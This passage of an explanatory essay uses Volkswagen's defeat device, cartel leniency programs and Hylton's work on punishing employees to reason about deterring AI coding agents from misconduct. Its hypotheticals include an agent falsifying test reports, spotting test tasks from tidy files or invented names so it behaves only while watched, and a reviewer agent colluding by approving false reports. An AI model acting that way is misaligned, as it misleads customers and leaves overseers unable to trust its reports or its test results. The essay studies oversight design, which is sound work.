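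A false test report harms the customer who relies on it, so it resembles misleading accounts more than pollution. The developer could therefore expect to lose business if customers were able to trace the failure to the report and switch to another developer. The coding agent loses nothing unless the developer turns that lost business into lower reward. Developers would also face little market pressure to improve if every developer's agents lied equally often.

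### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how a company can learn to recognize an inspection and comply only while it lasts. According to the statement of facts in its 2017 plea agreement, Volkswagen engineers realized in 2006 that a new diesel engine could not both meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides and appeal to customers. They wrote software that detected the official laboratory test, in which a car runs on rollers. The software, called a defeat device in US law, kept the emission controls fully working during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

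The fraud lasted for years and ended in stages:

- **2008:** Volkswagen began selling the affected cars in the United States.
- **May 2014:** Researchers at West Virginia University reported high emissions after measuring cars on the road with portable equipment.
- **December 2014:** Volkswagen announced a recall for a software update, which it presented to the authorities as a solution.
- **September 2015:** Regulators had refused to approve the next year's models without a proper explanation. Volkswagen admitted to the device, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused it publicly.
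- **June 2016:** Volkswagen agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back cars and compensate their owners.
- **January 2017:** It agreed to plead guilty and pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

The company also improved the device. Some cars began breaking down, and the engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. They added a function that checked the angle of the steering wheel, since a car being tested on rollers doesn't turn corners. Volkswagen installed this function in existing cars through software updates and told regulators and customers that the updates would improve the vehicles.

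In 2006, Volkswagen could hardly have predicted how large its penalties would be. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines had settled with the US government over defeat devices in 1.3 million engines. They paid $83.4 million in civil penalties, or about $64 per engine, although they also had to spend much more on cleaner technology. The law permitted far larger penalties, and by 2015 the maximum was $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the roughly 480,000 cars in the EPA's first accusation. A company that judged its risk from the 1998 settlement would have greatly underestimated it.

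An AI agent could make the same mistake if it learned about penalties from past cases. If the coding agent has seen only deductions of 5 units, an official maximum of 1,000 may not influence it. One huge penalty can teach later agents to expect larger penalties, but it comes too late to deter the misconduct it punishes.

The more important lesson is that the cars' software could detect the test from a few signals, because every car went through a known sequence of speeds in a laboratory. The coding agent could likewise detect test tasks from unusually tidy files or invented company names.

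Regulators responded by making tests harder to predict. Within days of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test cars under any conditions drivers could reasonably encounter. Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have also had to pass emissions tests on the road. The equivalent for the coding agent would be checking a random sample of real reports after customers receive them.

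An AI agent may be harder to investigate than Volkswagen in one respect. Volkswagen's engineers had to plan the deception, write code for it and discuss it with colleagues, and investigators could read the code and question the people. Training can give an agent the same rule without anybody intending it. The rule would then be spread across the agent's weights, and there might be no message describing it.

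### Rewarding the first to confess

Unlike the participants in Volkswagen's fraud, cartel members are competitors with reason to distrust each other. Leniency programs exploit this distrust by sparing the first member to confess. The US Justice Department had such a program before 1993, but it could refuse immunity at its discretion, and only about one company a year applied. In 1993, it made immunity essentially automatic for the first company to come forward, if the department didn't already know of the company's involvement.

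In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) examined 20 years of US cartel cases to measure the effect of this change. A fall in the number of discovered cartels could mean either that companies are forming fewer cartels or that the authorities are missing more of them. Miller's model therefore predicts how discoveries should change over time. They should jump at first, as existing cartels break up, if leniency makes detection easier, and later fall below their old level if it also deters new cartels.

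The data fit this pattern. Miller estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by 62% and lowered the cartel formation rate by 59%. These estimates depend on the model, and US penalties for price-fixing also became harsher in the 1990s, which could explain part of the decline. But harsher penalties alone don't easily explain the initial jump in detection. Leniency also became a main source of cases in Europe, where roughly two thirds of the formal accusations counted in *Triggering Inspections* (2008) were based on leniency applications.

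The program works by making each member afraid that another will confess first. Suppose one coding agent falsifies a report and the agent reviewing it approves it. Each gains 10 units, the penalty is 30, and the inspector catches only 10% of such cases. If each agent trusts the other not to confess, its expected penalty is 3. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will confess, its chance of being penalized rises to 55% and its expected penalty to 16.5. Confessing first then becomes the better choice, even though the inspector still catches only 10% of cases.

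Leniency also reduces the fine needed to break up a cartel, because a member can betray the others and escape the fine. In Allain and colleagues' model, with a 15% yearly chance of detection, leniency lowers the required fine from 6.7 to 5.7 times the yearly extra profit.

Whether leniency leads AI agents to confess depends largely on whether their goals differ. If both agents are copies that value each other's reward, neither gains by betraying the other. Copies may also reason alike, so each expects the other to stay silent if it does. A developer could make a race to confess more likely by using reviewers from another developer, or by rewarding the two agents separately for short-term results. Leniency doesn't help when one agent acts alone, because no other agent can confess first.

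Leniency also does not guarantee early discovery. In the car recycling case, Mercedes-Benz received immunity for revealing the cartel, but the collusion had lasted 15 years. A member has little reason to confess while the profits are good and the others seem loyal.

### Punishing the company or the employee

Volkswagen paid billions, but US courts also sent two of its employees to prison in 2017, one for 40 months and the other for seven years. In May 2025, a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers. Corporate fines fall on shareholders, and the managers who committed the offense may already have left. Punishing individuals seems to solve that problem.

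Hylton (2015), in *Deterrence and Antitrust Punishment*, argues that a company that wants to break the law can usually cancel out the threat to its employees by paying them more. Suppose an employee faces a probability z of getting caught and losing two years' wages in prison. The company offers a raise of λ, as a share of the wage, if the employee fixes prices. An employee who escapes detection receives the raise during those two years. In Hylton's basic model, the employee also receives it in an equally long period afterward, caught or not. Ignoring interest and wage growth, the employee comes out ahead if

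λ > z / (2 − z)

A raise of about 14% is enough to compensate an employee for the risk of prison if the chance of detection is 25%, and about 8% is enough if the chance is 15%. Doubling the sentence roughly doubles these figures, but Hylton doubts that courts would accept sentences long enough to make the raises impractical. Banning convicted employees from the industry has a similar limit, since the company can pay more to those who don't get caught.

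This calculation counts only the wages an employee would lose in prison. Hylton acknowledges that people also dread prison itself, but thinks a company could still compensate them. That compensation may have to be much larger than his figures suggest. Connor and Lande value a year in prison at $6 million, so a 25% chance of two years has an expected cost of $3 million. A 14% raise would not cover that for most managers, but a large cartel could still afford to pay it.

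Individual penalties matter more when the company wants to obey the law and an employee doesn't. Such a company can stop rewarding the offense, but it may still reward it by accident, for example by paying a department a bonus for higher profits without asking how the department earned them. It may also be unable to find out who was responsible until years later. Hylton considers this conflict less worrying, because a company that wants to comply has many ways to discourage its employees from breaking the law.

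Companies may even use individual punishment to protect themselves. When they negotiate guilty pleas, they specify which employees prosecutors may still charge, often middle managers. Hylton suggests that companies may choose middle managers to carry out an offense because they are easier to compensate after prison than senior executives. A developer could similarly blame one model version and withdraw it, while training its successor with the same rewards.

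Hylton's argument applies even more strongly to AI agents, because a developer can raise an agent's reward at no expense. Suppose a regulator requires a deduction of 30 units for every false report that an inspector finds. If inspectors find half of the false reports, the expected deduction is 15 units, which exceeds the coding agent's gain of 10. But a developer that profits from reports of passing tests can raise the reward for them until a false report brings the agent 16 units more than an honest one. The agent can then expect more reward from falsifying reports than from honesty. To prevent this, the regulator has to penalize the developer by more than the developer earns from the false reports.

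A developer that wants honest reports can still make the same mistake as the company with the careless bonus. If it rewards the agent for passing tests and rarely checks how the agent passed them, its rewards encourage falsification. A fine would give the developer a reason to look for the problem and correct it.
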